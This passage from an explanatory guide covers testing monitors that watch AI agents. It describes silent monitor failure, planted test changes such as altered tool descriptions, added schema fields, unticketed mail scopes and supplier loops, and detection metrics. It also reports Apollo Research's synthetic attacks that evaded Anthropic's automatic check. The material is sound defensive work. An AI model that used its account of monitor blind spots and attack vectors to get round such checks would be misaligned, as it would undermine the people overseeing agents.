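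A monitor can also fail while appearing to work, for example because an update disconnected it or it now approves everything. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives customers a test prompt that the service always blocks. A company using the service could send this prompt every few minutes and raise an alert if it gets through. A blocked prompt shows that the service can still block a call, but not that the detector would recognise a real attack.

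### Testing the whole system with planned changes

The company should make harmless test changes and follow each one through to the response. This can reveal problems that testing each detector separately would miss, such as an alert sent to a mailbox nobody reads or an analyst who lacks permission to revoke a token.

| Planned change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence to a tool's description on a test server | The hash comparison finds it, and the alert shows the new sentence |
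| Add an optional bank account field to a schema | The gateway rejects calls that use the field |
| Give a test agent's token `mail:send` without a ticket | The permission comparison finds it, and software removes the scope |
| Create forty supplier checks with the same supplier number | The loop measure raises an alert, and the shared limit stops further attempts |
| Combine a changed description, a new scope and one email to a company mailbox | One joined alert appears at the top of the queue |
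| Disconnect the monitor for ten minutes | Emails wait, look-ups continue, and staff get a warning |

One person outside the team should know the schedule, so that a test doesn't lead to a real emergency and nobody dismisses a real attack as a test. The company also has to undo each change afterwards and remove the test data from its baselines.

Anthropic's study tested reviewers safely by changing only the text they saw, so the dangerous command never ran, even if they approved it. A company could do the same with a payment request for a dummy supplier.

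Some tests should stay secret from the people who tune the detectors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had evaded Anthropic's automatic check, and withheld another set. After Anthropic improved it, the check caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic found the new misses only by repeating the old attacks.

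AWS recommends testing containment every quarter. The company can run tests that take little effort, such as changing a tool's description, every week, and should repeat them after any update to the gateway or the agent.

### Four figures to report

| Figure | Calculation | Example for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Planted changes that raised an alert ÷ all planted changes | 21 ÷ 24 = 88% |
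| Time to detection | Time from the change to the first alert | Median 4 minutes, longest 19 hours |
| Alerts per analyst per day | Alerts ÷ analysts ÷ working days | 660 ÷ 3 ÷ 22 = 10 |
| Share of alerts that were real | Alerts that required action ÷ alerts reviewed, leaving out tests | 33 ÷ 660 = 5% |

The company should publish the four together, because raising the threshold improves the last two but lets more attacks through. It should also report them separately for each signal. Exact comparisons find nearly every planted schema edit, so in a month with many such edits, the combined figures would hide a weak detector for unusual parameters. With only 24 tests, a measured rate of 88 per cent is consistent with a true rate from about 68 to 97 per cent. The planted changes also cover only attacks that someone at the company thought of.

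Time to detection doesn't include the time taken to respond. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes attack surface minutes, a measure of how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. An agent can make many calls in a minute, so the company should also count the harmful calls that went through before containment.

Few companies have published such figures for 2025 or 2026, and the main ones come from vendors describing their own products. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) reports that Salesforce's system reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading customers' prompts. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* adds that these prompts come from more than 12,000 active agents a day in 55,000 customer organisations. A small team could read 30 alerts, but neither summary gives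 the share that were real or the number of attacks the system missed, so the low count doesn't show how well the system detects attacks.

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful but doesn't say how many of the blocks were justified. A company will therefore have to run a trial to measure its own rates before letting the system block calls.
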